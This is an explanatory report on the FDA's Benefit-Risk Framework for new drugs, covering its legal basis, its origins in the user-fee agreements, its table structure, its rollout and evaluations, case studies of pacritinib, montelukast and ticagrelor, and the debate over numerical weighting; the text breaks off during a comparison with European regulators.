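# The FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework for New Drugs

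## What FDA must decide and the table it uses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the Benefit-Risk Framework, a standard table with a short written summary, to explain why a new drug's benefits do or do not outweigh its risks. FDA's reviewers fill it in when they assess a marketing application, a company's request to sell a new drug (a new drug application) or a biological product such as a vaccine (a biologics license application). FDA introduced the table in a 2013 plan, revised it in 2017 and explained it to drug companies in guidance issued in October 2023. The table describes benefits and risks in words rather than scores. Some critics want FDA to give them numerical weights, and others want patients to have more say in the trade-off.

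### The legal test

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows FDA to approve a new drug only if the drug is safe and effective for the uses given in its labelling. The Act requires the company to prove effectiveness with substantial evidence that the drug has the effect claimed for it. FDA's guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), says that "substantial evidence" refers to both the quality and the quantity of the evidence. A separate statute requires proof that biological products are "safe, pure, and potent". FDA has long read potency to include effectiveness, and it generally wants substantial evidence for these products too.

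The statutes and regulations do not explicitly define "safe", as FDA acknowledged at the start of its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), the plan that introduced the table. Since every drug can cause some harm, FDA judges a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. That judgment depends on the disease and the alternative treatments. FDA may accept a serious risk in a drug for patients who have no other treatment, but it is likely to accept less risk in a drug for a condition with many gentler options, or in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

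FDA is less flexible about effectiveness. For a serious disease with few or no approved therapies, it may accept greater risk or uncertainty, and smaller trials if the disease is rare, but the company must still meet the substantial evidence standard. FDA therefore rejects a drug without a proven effect, even if the drug is harmless and patients badly need a treatment.

In its 2023 guidance, FDA defines benefit-risk assessment as an informed judgement on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when it is used as labelled, given the uncertainties about both and the available means of managing the risks. For a favourable judgement, FDA must find that the evidence describes the benefits and risks well enough, and that the benefits to the intended population will outweigh the risks. Sometimes FDA also counts harm to other people, such as misuse of opioid painkillers, or accidental exposure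 to them, among people who were never prescribed them.

Weighing benefit against risk is simple when a drug has a clear clinical benefit and reviewers have found no serious risk. When they have found one, several things can still support approval. The drug may improve the most important outcome of a life-threatening disease, or work in patients whom existing treatments fail. A lower dose may keep most of the benefit with less of the harm. Patients may be able to tell early whether the drug is helping, and stop if it is not. FDA can also limit the approved use to patients who stand to gain more, or require a boxed warning (the most prominent safety warning in a US drug label). It can require further studies after approval, or a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that goes beyond labelling. Because approval often has conditions like these, the record of a decision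 has to explain them as well as the verdict.

### Why a fee agreement carried the reform

FDA promised to build a standard table as part of an agreement about the fees that companies pay it to review their drugs. Congress authorized these fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 and must renew the act every five years, as FDA's *Completed PDUFA VI Deliverables* explains. The first PDUFA funded review before approval, reduced a backlog of applications and set predictable timelines, according to slides from FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Each renewal has tied the fees to performance goals that FDA and the industry negotiate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* notes, and those goals have changed along with the science of drug regulation.

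Many of the goals concern speed. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2013 Through 2017*, the letter for the fifth version of the Act (PDUFA V), commits the agency to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) and new biological products within ten months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. A table for explaining decisions ended up alongside such targets partly because of timing. FDA had begun work on a structured approach in 2009, and benefit-risk assessment became a key topic when talks on PDUFA V opened in 2010.

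The subject also suited the fee talks, which, according to the FDA slides, cover improvements to the review process and exclude policy. A template that reviewers fill in counts as process, but a new standard for approval would not. Companies had their own reason to want the template, since a clearer view of FDA's thinking helps them decide which development programmes to pursue.

As a result, FDA promised a five-year plan, two public workshops, revised review templates, staff training, an evaluation of the results, and a series of meetings where patients would describe their diseases and treatments. The draft plan was due by the end of 2012, and FDA published it in February 2013.

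In section 905 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act, signed into law on 9 July 2012, Congress required FDA to "implement a structured risk-benefit assessment framework in the new drug approval process". The stated purposes are balanced consideration of benefits and risks, a consistent and systematic approach to decisions, and communication of a new drug's benefits and risks. The requirement governs how FDA organises and explains its decision but, under a proviso, does not alter the criteria for evaluating an application. FDA intended the 2013 plan to fulfil this requirement as well as the fee commitment.

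### From past decisions to a template

In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, recommended that FDA develop a systematic approach to risk-benefit analysis for use before and after approval. *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission* (Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff, 2026) presents the framework as FDA's response. In the 2013 plan, FDA stressed its own motives. The leaders of its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research wanted to explain their decisions more clearly and consistently, and to place reviewers' detailed findings in the wider context of patient care.

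FDA began designing the table by studying decisions it had already made. With help from a contractor, IMS Government Solutions, the drug centre chose past cases in which benefits and risks had been hard to weigh, because it thought difficult decisions most needed a clear explanation. The cases included approvals, refusals and actions on drugs already on the market. The team interviewed each scientific discipline involved in a decision and the managers with authority to make it, looking for a structure that reviewers already followed without stating it. The table therefore began as a description of how FDA already reasoned, so reviewers could easily recognise it, but it could do little to correct their habits.

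One case that FDA could discuss publicly was Tysabri, a drug for relapsing multiple sclerosis. FDA approved it in 2004, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2005 after reports linked it to progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and frequently fatal neurological condition. In 2006, patients, relatives and doctors told an advisory committee how the drug had helped, and patients said they would accept the risk. The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back, and FDA agreed but restricted its distribution. Other treatments existed, but Tysabri was more effective, and the disease is progressively disabling. The decision therefore depended partly on facts about multiple sclerosis and rival drugs that would not appear in a report on Tysabri's safety data alone. FDA found similar patterns in other cases, so it gave the disease and its existing treatments their own rows in the table.

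In fiscal year 2012 the drug centre tried the template on six applications under review, all for new molecular entities or biological products. Review teams started entering the important benefits and risks halfway through the review, guided by questions in each cell, and revised the entries as they settled issues and found new ones. Staff and decision-makers reported that the format captured their main considerations concisely. They also warned that the table had to fit into their existing work rather than add to it, so FDA planned to build it into the documents reviewers already wrote.

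### Rows and columns

The 2013 table has five rows and two columns, with a summary beneath them. *Analysis of Condition* describes the disease and how severe it is. *Current Treatment Options* covers the other therapies, how well they work and where they fall short of patients' needs. Together, these two rows give the therapeutic context. They do not depend on the drug under review, so FDA can prepare them for any disease and update them as treatments change.

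The other three rows concern the drug itself. *Benefit* covers the trial results, what the measured outcomes mean for patients, and any differences between groups of patients. FDA's 2023 guidance added points such as how long the effect lasts and whether some patients benefit far more than average. *Risk* covers the severity and reversibility of side effects, whether the company has studied enough people to detect them, and the chance that doctors will monitor patients less closely than the trial investigators did. *Risk Management* lists measures that could reduce harm or direct the drug to patients for whom the risk is acceptable.

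Each row has two cells. Reviewers use the first, *Evidence and Uncertainties*, to record the facts, what remains unknown, and the assumptions they made about the unknowns. In the second, *Conclusions and Reasons*, they state what they conclude from this for the decision and why. The *Benefit-Risk Summary Assessment* then combines the rows, applies the legal standard, and explains the label and any further studies FDA requires. If members of the review team disagreed, the summary should record the disagreement and how FDA resolved it.

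FDA separated facts from conclusions because experts who accept the same facts can still disagree about the drug. Suppose a new drug works about as well as existing ones but has side effects that are worse in some respects. One reviewer may think patients would benefit from having another option, while another may want proof that the drug works where others have failed. If both views appear in a single narrative, an outsider can easily mistake this for a disagreement about the data. Putting facts and conclusions in separate columns shows that the reviewers disagree about how much risk to accept.

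In practice, the columns don't fully separate scientific facts from value-laden judgements, although Eggers and colleagues describe them as doing so. The evidence column includes assumptions, which take judgement to choose, and the conclusions column includes assessments of how strong the evidence is, which are largely scientific. The layout still helps a reader find the point of disagreement.

### Who drafts, revises and signs

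After the pilot, FDA proposed that three people work on the table in turn. The primary clinical reviewer, usually a physician, drafts it. A cross-discipline team leader revises it with input from other specialists, such as statisticians and pharmacologists. The signatory authority, who makes and signs the final decision, reviews and completes the table.

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), the successor to the 2013 plan, describes a longer version of this chain that the drug centre built. The clinical reviewer, team leader, division director and office director each had a document with space for the table, and each could draw on the earlier versions. For new molecular entities and new biological products, the office director signs, and that director's table represents FDA's final determination. In some of the drug centre's reviews, the whole team works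 on one document, and one person, typically the team leader, fills in the table. At the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, the clinical reviewer completes the table. The review chair or signatory authority then writes a separate benefit-risk assessment in prose.

### Rollout and later changes

FDA had planned to introduce the table in stages by fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The two centres introduced it at different speeds.

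| Type of application | Planned in 2013 | Biologics centre | Drug centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular entities and new biological products | Fiscal years 2014–2015 | May 2013 | March 2015 |
| Supplements seeking new or wider uses | Fiscal year 2016 | May 2013 | August 2017, for many types |
| All original new drug applications | Fiscal year 2017 | Not applicable | August 2017, with some exceptions |

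The biologics centre started ahead of schedule. The drug centre met the first target late in the planned window and reached the supplements about a year late. FDA had expected to post completed tables by September 2014, but those from the drug centre's rollout did not begin to appear until near the end of 2015. The public could read them only for approved drugs, because in 2018 FDA still published no information about applications it had not approved.

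In fiscal year 2017 the drug centre merged *Risk* and *Risk Management* into one row because it considered them "intricately linked". A risk matters less if doctors can detect and reverse it, so reviewers had been describing the same problem twice. The table has had four rows since. FDA also renamed the summary *Conclusions Regarding Benefit-Risk*.

The 2018 plan covered PDUFA VI, the agreement for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and followed an outside evaluation that had recommended only minor changes. FDA promised in the plan to hold a public meeting, issue guidance for companies, update staff procedures and begin a second evaluation in 2021. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy held the meeting on 16 May 2019 (FDA, *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*). FDA had intended to issue the draft guidance by the end of June 2020, the deadline in the 21st Century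 Cures Act of 2016, but issued it fifteen months late, on 29 September 2021. The Act also required FDA to explain how it would use information from patients.

In 2019 the drug centre introduced an integrated review, in which specialists write together about the main issues of an application instead of each filing a separate report. The table moved into the executive summary at the front, where an outside reader can find it without reading the full review.

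FDA issued the final guidance in October 2023. It does not bind FDA or companies, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance covers approval decisions and later decisions about marketed drugs, including boxed warnings and REMS. It does not directly address permission for a first trial in humans or access to unapproved drugs outside trials.

Use of the table after approval has lagged behind FDA's original plan. In 2013 FDA expected reviewers to update a drug's table whenever new information led them to reassess the drug's benefits and risks. In 2018 it was exploring "more systematic use" of the table for marketed drugs, and in 2026 Eggers and colleagues still listed such use as an opportunity.

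Later fee agreements have added little. FDA's letter for PDUFA VII, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, has two paragraphs on benefit-risk assessment. In them, FDA commits to keep applying the framework and to look for ways to improve it, but sets no date and promises no new deliverable. In the part on patients, FDA commits to issue draft guidance by 30 September 2026 on patient preference information, which is evidence of how much patients value particular benefits and risks and which trade-offs they would accept.

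In August 2026, FDA released its proposals for PDUFA VIII, which covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), FDA would apply the lessons of its benefit-risk work in routine review. The summary lists no separate benefit-risk project. FDA would also publish case studies of how patient experience data affected actual decisions. These data describe how patients live with a condition or its treatment and what they prefer. The public could comment on the proposals until 16 October 2026. FDA's authority to collect PDUFA fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress passes new legislation, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page.

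## FDA's case for written judgement under uncertainty

FDA weighs benefits against risks in words because it regards the last step of the decision as a judgement that no calculation can replace. The law sets broad principles but does not settle decisions on particular drugs, and the evidence on a new drug always leaves some questions open. FDA argued in its 2013 plan that reviewers have to use their training and experience to decide such cases.

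More data may not settle a disagreement between reviewers about how much risk to accept. Reasonable experts can give different weight to how severe a side effect is, how often existing treatments fail and how much harm the disease does. FDA therefore wants the reasoning and any dissent on record, which also helps it treat similar drugs alike. In 2013 the agency planned a database of completed benefit-risk tables that reviewers could consult as precedents.

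BioCentury, a biotechnology news service, examined the tables reviewers had filled in for 70 products approved since mid-2015. Most FDA divisions consistently listed the benefits and risks, gave reasons for uncertainty and, where staff had disagreed, identified the deciding factor. One of the drug centre's six offices, which covered neurology, psychiatry, and heart and kidney drugs, stood out for discussing how much weight each benefit and risk had carried in complicated decisions. The other offices presumably explained this weighing less fully, although FDA's argument depends on reviewers explaining it.

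### Objections to scoring

Some outsiders had urged FDA to give each benefit and risk a numerical weight and add up the results. FDA replied in 2013 that the choice of weights would be "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 10 disabling relapses and causes 15 serious infections. The drug passes by 20 to 15 if a relapse counts twice as much as an infection, but fails by 10 to 15 if they count equally. The result depends on whether a relapse counts more than 1.5 times as much as an infection, which reviewers can't determine from the trial data.

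FDA also feared that a model would obscure such choices. A reader who sees a score of 20 against 15 may mistake it for a finding, although it depends on a weight someone chose. If a model included a dozen outcomes and several assumptions about missing data, few readers could trace the total back to its sources.

FDA's last objection was that scoring seems best suited to a yes-or-no choice, whereas FDA often approves a drug on conditions that keep a safety problem under control. Tysabri, the multiple sclerosis drug, returned to the market only with restricted distribution, so its risk depended partly on what FDA decided.

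Written judgement also involves weights, which weakens the complaint that a scoring model's weights are arbitrary. A reviewer who approves the imaginary drug for its effect on relapses must in effect think a relapse is at least 1.5 times as bad as an infection, even if the reviewer never writes that down. Conditional approval is a harder problem for a scoring model, because an analyst would have to score each possible version of the approval and guess how well each safeguard would work.

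FDA wants reviewers to quantify the size and frequency of each effect as far as possible, but to keep the final weighing in words. By 2023, FDA accepted in its guidance that a combined analysis of benefits and risks submitted by a company could be useful when the trade-offs are complex, ideally if planned with the agency early on. Such an analysis can inform the decision but does not determine it, and it cannot make up for a poorly run development programme. FDA's own reviewers had already tried numerical weights in 2019, for the heart drug ticagrelor.

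### What FDA does not know when it decides

In its 2023 guidance, FDA names seven sources of uncertainty and suggests how companies can reduce many of them during drug development.

| Source | What FDA may not know | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | How it varies and progresses, and which patients face the most danger | Look for markers that predict who will benefit or suffer serious harm |
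| Trial design | Whether the participants, comparison treatment and measured outcomes match ordinary use | Measure how patients feel, function or survive; compare the drug with an approved one |
| The estimates | How far chance, missing data or bias has distorted the results | Randomise and blind the trial; enrol enough people to measure an expected serious risk |
| Other medicines | Whether the drug helps or interferes when patients add it to existing treatment | Study the combination |
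| Risk controls | Whether untested safeguards, such as regular monitoring, would work in practice | Try out in the trial safeguards that clinics could adopt |
| Patients' priorities | Which benefits patients value and which risks they would accept | Collect this information during development |
| Manufacturing | Whether a new process affects the quality of the product | Supply more data on quality |

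One of the two problems FDA chose for special attention in 2013 was that trials differ from ordinary care. Investigators often exclude from trials people who take other medicines, have other chronic illnesses or are over a certain age. Patients may also take a diabetes or blood pressure drug for far longer than any trial lasted.

The other problem was the uneven quality of evidence about harm. Companies design trials to measure a benefit they specify in advance, but evidence of harm comes from many places, including doctors' reports of single cases, studies of medical records and trials designed to measure something else. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing at all among 3,000 people who take the drug in a trial. False alarms are also common. Investigators who compare 100 kinds of side effect at the usual 5 percent threshold should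 expect about five apparent differences by chance, even if the drug causes none of them. FDA therefore wanted reviewers to record where each finding came from, how strong it was and how uncertainty about it affected the decision.

### How much uncertainty FDA accepts

FDA accepts more uncertainty about drugs for serious, poorly treated diseases because patients with a fatal, untreatable disease may die before another trial ends. Patients with a mild condition and several existing options lose little by waiting. For serious diseases, FDA can use accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure that is likely to predict a real benefit, such as a change in a scan or blood test. The company may then have to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

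Rare diseases also limit the size of trials because there are few patients to enrol. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of participants, so a trial with a quarter of the patients has about twice the margin of error. When FDA accepts a smaller trial for this reason, it expects a stronger design. Randomisation, blinding, adequate length and careful selection of patients all help a small trial produce a clear result. FDA presents good design partly as a duty to the participants, who deserve interpretable results for their willingness to join.

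FDA's separate guidance on effectiveness, not the framework, covers how many trials a company needs, including when one study is enough. A change in that policy would alter the evidence that reviewers enter in the framework's table but not the table itself.

When doubt remains about a drug, FDA can attach conditions to its approval that reduce exposure to a possible danger, such as label warnings, patient leaflets called Medication Guides, narrower approved uses and REMS. These measures don't show whether the danger is real. To find out, FDA can require further trials before or after approval, or observational studies of people who take the drug in ordinary care.

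If a suspected risk looks less likely as studies accumulate, FDA may remove a boxed warning or lift a REMS. If a new harm later appears, FDA may tighten the label or, rarely, the drug may leave the market. FDA tells companies to report a potentially serious safety problem promptly rather than wait for the next periodic report.

### Pacritinib, row by row

FDA approved pacritinib, sold as Vonjo, in 2022 despite unusually large gaps in the evidence. Eggers and colleagues cite the drug's completed benefit-risk table as an example of the framework in use. The drug's label, reports on its trials and FDA's notices contain facts for each of the table's four rows.

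*Analysis of Condition* concerns myelofibrosis, a rare bone marrow disease that often enlarges the spleen. The disease can arise on its own or follow either of two other blood disorders. According to Blood Cancer United, a patient organisation, the approval covers adults with intermediate- or high-risk disease and a platelet count below 50 × 10⁹ per litre. Platelets help blood to clot, so these patients are prone to bleeding even before taking any drug.

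For *Current Treatment Options*, a later trial called PACIFICA illustrates the alternatives to pacritinib. Cleveland Clinic's *Pacritinib moves closer to FDA approval for myelofibrosis* reports that doctors in the comparison group could choose among treatments that included low-dose ruxolitinib, corticosteroids, hydroxyurea, thalidomide and lenalidomide. This variety suggests that these patients had no single standard treatment. In the same article, Dr Gerds says pacritinib is appealing because it spares platelet production, so it can relieve symptoms without lowering the platelet count.

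Most of the difficulty is in the *Benefit* row. Investigators compared pacritinib with the best available therapy by counting the patients whose spleens had shrunk by at least 35 percent after six months. The analysis covered only 63 patients, 35 men and 28 women, according to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Vonjo*. If the two treatment groups were about equal in size, a single patient could change a group's result by about three percentage points.

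FDA's *Integrated Review* of pacritinib identifies further problems with the main trial, PERSIST-2. The trial stopped early and failed on one of its coprimary endpoints, the main outcomes investigators chose in advance. A dose of 400 mg once a day also appeared to shrink spleens less than the recommended dose of 200 mg twice a day, although the daily total was the same. In a separate section, reviewers explained the scientific basis for finding substantial evidence of effectiveness.

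Under *Risk and Risk Management*, the FDA label lists diarrhoea, low platelets, nausea, anaemia and swelling of the limbs as the most common side effects, each in at least 20 percent of patients. The disease also lowers platelets, so the rate of low platelets among treated patients does not by itself show that the drug caused them, and does not necessarily contradict Dr Gerds.

FDA warned in its approval notice that patients who bleed may have to pause or stop treatment, and that patients with an active serious infection should wait until it clears. It also warned of heart attack, stroke, blood clots and cancer. Its knowledge of these risks for this drug was incomplete, so it relied on evidence that a similar drug had increased them, particularly in certain patients.

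FDA granted accelerated approval based on spleen shrinkage, which left open whether patients would feel better or live longer. The National Cancer Institute's *Pacritinib Citrate* notes that, as a condition of approval, further trials had to confirm a clinical benefit. The confirmatory trial was PACIFICA, and at the time of approval its results were expected in mid-2025, according to OncLive's *FDA approves pacritinib for intermediate or high risk myelofibrosis*. Patients would therefore use the drug for about three years before the results were known. Safety information also continued to arrive after approval. In response to an application of May 2026, FDA added rash and low blood sugar to the list of reactions reported from use after approval (FDA's *NDA 208712/S-009 Supplement Approval*).

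### Montelukast, a decision after approval

In 2020 FDA had to reconsider montelukast, a medicine for asthma and allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies) that many children take. Reports since approval had raised concern about psychiatric and neurological side effects, but scientists were unsure to what extent the drug caused them. FDA's options ranged from asking for more research, which would restrict patients least, to adding a boxed warning or narrowing the approved use.

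According to Eggers and colleagues, a small decision-support team inside the drug centre first helped the reviewers agree on their aims: to discourage inappropriate use outside the approved conditions, keep the drug available to patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, and stay consistent with earlier decisions. The reviewers then judged how each option would serve those aims and what unintended effects it might have.

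FDA reached different conclusions for the two diseases. Allergic rhinitis is bothersome but has several other treatments, while asthma is more serious and has fewer. FDA added a boxed warning and narrowed the approved use only for allergic rhinitis. The suspected harm was the same in both groups of patients, so the difference came from the therapeutic context. The case also shows that reviewers can compare several conditional outcomes without numerical weights, although a specialist decision-support team helped them. That team was no longer in service as of April 2025, after FDA reorganised.

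### Two evaluations

FDA hired Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, in September 2015 to find out whether the table was working. The firm studied 43 applications for new molecular entities and new biological products that FDA received between March 2015 and February 2016. It examined 142 documents and interviewed 104 FDA staff, 45 company representatives and 154 outsiders such as patients and healthcare providers. It delivered its report in 2017.

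The table appeared in 87 percent of the relevant review documents, and in nearly all of the later ones. Among the FDA staff interviewed, 75 percent saw some value in it for organising or documenting their thinking, or for giving a concise view of the review. Twenty-five percent thought it served chiefly to communicate with people outside FDA. On average, staff, companies and outsiders all rated the completed tables between "good" and "excellent" for clarity and usefulness. Most of the companies and outsiders thought the tables suited motivated readers who already knew something about the disease.

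Eastern Research Group also tested whether the tables matched the longer reviews. An FDA expert who had not seen the original tables wrote new ones from the detailed reviews alone, and the two sets agreed well. This is good evidence that reviewers summarised their own documents faithfully, but the test could not show whether those documents included everything that influenced the decision.

Some readers valued FDA's habit of including several versions of the table, one from each level of review, because they could see individual opinions. Others found the versions repetitive and potentially confusing. This criticism is awkward for FDA's case because the separate versions are one of the places where outsiders can see reviewers disagree. Some readers also asked for more about the dilemmas reviewers had faced.

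The evaluation measured whether people found the tables clear and useful, but did not test whether FDA made better decisions with them. That would have required a standard for a good decision and a comparison with similar decisions made without the tables. The results may also have been more favorable because the company representatives interviewed all came from firms whose products FDA had approved.

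The second evaluation, due in fiscal year 2021, was to use the 2017 results as a baseline, examine how reviewers across the agency used the table and identify best practices. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2022 says an outside contractor completed it but gives no findings. The evaluation is not on FDA's list of completed PDUFA VI deliverables, which includes several other outside assessments but omits work intended for internal use. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have become more consistent since 2017.

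### Refused drugs

In the 2017 interviews, companies asked FDA to give them, in private, the tables for their own refused applications. Outsiders wanted FDA to publish such tables, which it did not do at the time. Their absence matters because FDA defends written judgement as a way to show how much risk it will accept, and approved drugs reveal only risks that FDA found tolerable. A reader would need to compare them with refused drugs for similar diseases to find the limit of what FDA will accept.

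FDA began releasing refusal letters in 2025, which gives outsiders part of that comparison. In a refusal letter, FDA tells the company that its application is not ready for approval and identifies the deficiencies it must address before trying again. The letter therefore need not include several things that a completed table should: a description of the disease and its existing treatments, a full account of the drug's benefits, and a record of any reviewers' support for approval.

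## The case for numerical weights

Supporters of numerical weights want the FDA to state the weights its written decisions already imply, so that others can check them and compare decisions.

Suppose one team approves the imaginary relapse drug, which implies that a relapse is at least 1.5 times as bad as an infection. Another team refuses a second drug for the same disease, which would prevent 10 relapses and cause 12 infections per 1,000 patients. That refusal implies that a relapse is at most 1.2 times as bad as an infection. The decisions conflict unless the drugs differ in some other way, such as one having better evidence. A reader could easily miss the conflict in two well-written explanations but would see it at once in two lists of weights.

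FDA objected in 2013 that any choice of weights is debatable. Supporters can reply that outsiders can only debate a weight they can see. A doctor who disagrees with a published weight can change it, recalculate, and check whether the conclusion changes.

*Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) urges regulators everywhere to adopt a common numerical method. It argues that experts judge single effects and trade-offs well, and should leave combining those judgements to a formula. Group members can then use different weights and still agree on the result, if every set of weights favours the same option. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry body, also argued for more quantitative tools in its 2018 comments.

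Some FDA officials were sympathetic to numerical methods. Mezher (2017) reported in *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment* that Richard Moscicki, a deputy director of the drug centre, thought formal versions of these methods might help with FDA's hardest decisions. Richard Forshee of the biologics centre wanted analysts to test such models on data they had not used to build them. He added that nobody expected a model to replace judgement.

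### How the method works

The method that Chisholm and colleagues recommend is multicriteria decision analysis. Analysts first define the decision and list the options, which usually include giving no treatment or a placebo. They choose the outcomes that matter and score each option on each outcome, typically from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then give each outcome a weight for its importance and combine the results:

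V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

Here V(a) is the total for option a, s₁(a) is its score on the first outcome, and w₁ is the weight of that outcome. The weights add up to 1. Finally, the analysts run a sensitivity test, in which they change the weights or the data and check whether the same option still has the highest total.

THEMIS, a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor, provides real numbers for an example. Ticagrelor stops platelets from clumping into clots, so it can prevent heart attacks and strokes but also causes bleeding. According to *Rationale, design and baseline characteristics of the effect of ticagrelor*, the investigators randomised 19,220 patients aged 50 or over who had type 2 diabetes and narrowed heart arteries but no known history of heart attack or stroke. All took low-dose aspirin plus either ticagrelor or a placebo.

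In the ticagrelor group, 7.7 percent of patients died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 8.5 percent in the placebo group (Ahlers, John and colleagues, 2025, *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease*). The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal assessment report Brilique* reports major bleeding in 2.2 percent of the ticagrelor group and 1.0 percent of the placebo group. For every 1,000 patients, ticagrelor therefore prevented about 8 cardiovascular events and caused about 12 major bleeds. The benefit outweighs the harm only if a major bleed counts for less than two thirds as much as a cardiovascular event.

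The formula gives the same answer. Let both scales run from 100, when no patient has the outcome, to 0, when 10 percent do. Ticagrelor scores 23 on cardiovascular events and 78 on bleeding, while placebo scores 15 and 90. The totals depend on the weights:

| Weight on cardiovascular events | Weight on major bleeds | Ticagrelor total | Placebo total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
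| 0.7 | 0.3 | 39.5 | 37.5 |

Placebo scores higher when the outcomes count equally, and ticagrelor scores higher once cardiovascular events carry more than 0.6 of the weight. A weight applies to the full range of a scale, so it means little without that range. If the bleeding scale ran only from 0 to 5 percent, each bleed would change the score by twice as much, and the analysts would have to halve the weight on bleeding relative to the weight on events to compensate.

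This simplified illustration is not FDA's analysis. It gives a death the same weight as a mild heart attack, and a fatal bleed the same weight as one that doctors can stop. A stroke caused by bleeding in the brain could even be counted on both the benefit and risk sides.

### Checking the two-thirds threshold

The percentages for events and bleeds probably do not cover the same patients over the same time. EMA also gives estimates for the first 36 months that adjust for patients leaving the count early. For cardiovascular events, the estimates are 6.9 and 7.6 percent, lower than the totals for the whole trial, as expected when investigators followed many patients for longer. For major bleeding, they are 2.7 and 1.2 percent, higher than the totals. This could happen if investigators stopped counting bleeds soon after a patient stopped the drug, and about a fifth of the ticagrelor group stopped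 because of side effects.

By the EMA's figures, ticagrelor prevents 7 events and causes 15 bleeds per 1,000 patients, so its benefit outweighs its harm only if a bleed counts for less than about 0.47 of an event. *Extending the Product Label for Ticagrelor* (Armstrong, 2021) reports that treating 138 patients for 36 months prevents one event, and treating 93 causes one major bleed. Those numbers bring the threshold back to about 0.67.

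Chance matters more than the choice between these figures. EMA reports a hazard ratio of 0.90 for cardiovascular events, meaning that the rate was about 10 percent lower with ticagrelor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.99. At the placebo rate of 8.5 percent, that interval corresponds to a range of roughly 16 prevented events per 1,000 patients down to one. If the number of extra bleeds stays at 12, the threshold falls from about 1.3 to less than 0.1 across that range, so reviewers who agreed on the weight of a bleed could still disagree about the drug.

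### FDA's analysis of ticagrelor

The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 for patients with acute coronary syndromes, such as a heart attack. In 2019 its reviewers considered extending the approval to patients who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Eggers and colleagues report that the reviewers' initial assessment, which was qualitative, suggested the drug caused more harm than it prevented. The reviewers thought comparing counts of outcomes missed how much those outcomes differed in importance, and they asked the drug centre's Decision Support and Analysis Staff for help.

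This small group of operations research analysts and social scientists worked only on request. It was separate from both the review teams and the chain of officials who make the decisions, so it had no decision of its own to defend. For ticagrelor, it ran FDA's first multicriteria decision analysis of this kind, with six outcomes: cardiovascular death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery), fatal bleeding, bleeding inside the skull, and other major bleeding. The finer list separated strokes caused by clots from those caused by bleeding, and fatal events from nonfatal ones.

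The staff asked the reviewers to judge trade-offs between these outcomes and calculated relative weights from the answers. For example, they might have asked how many major bleeds a reviewer would accept to prevent one stroke. According to Armstrong, the reviewers disagreed substantially, especially about stroke and bleeding inside the skull. The staff then tested how much the overall balance depended on these judgements.

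Eggers and colleagues say that the exercise made the team re-examine some important uncertainties and approve the new use with more confidence. One uncertainty was ticagrelor's effect on cardiovascular death, which was slightly more common with the drug, although the difference was well within the range of chance. The staff concluded that the true effect was "at worst neutral", partly because ticagrelor had reduced such deaths in PLATO, an earlier trial in patients at much higher risk. Armstrong replied that one could equally argue the opposite, since the patients in THEMIS were at lower risk and had benefited less than expected.

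He also questioned FDA's omission of minor and moderate bleeding, which can make patients' lives worse and lead them to stop treatment. FDA treated major bleeding as manageable. Both choices favoured the drug before anyone had set a weight. The reviewers judged the trade-offs after the trial had ended, when it is harder to rule out that a preferred verdict influenced the weights. Armstrong wanted FDA to fix the importance of each outcome in advance and to discuss it publicly with doctors, trial investigators, companies and patients. FDA had not called an advisory committee on the new use because it saw no scientific or technical dispute.

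On 28 May 2020, FDA approved ticagrelor to reduce the risk of a first heart attack or stroke in patients with coronary artery disease who are at high risk of one. The label does not limit this use to patients with diabetes, although everyone in the THEMIS trial had diabetes. The THEMIS investigators had concluded that the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable.

### Europe and Canada on the same trial

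EMA reached the opposite conclusion from FDA. European assessors present their evidence in an effects table, where they list the rate of each important benefit and harm in the treated and untreated groups and note how reliable the figures are. The table for ticagrelor includes breathlessness, which affected 21.4 percent of patients on the drug and 7.3 percent on placebo. FDA's table has no fixed place for such figures, although FDA suggests in its 2023 guidance that companies may sometimes present their own effects table.

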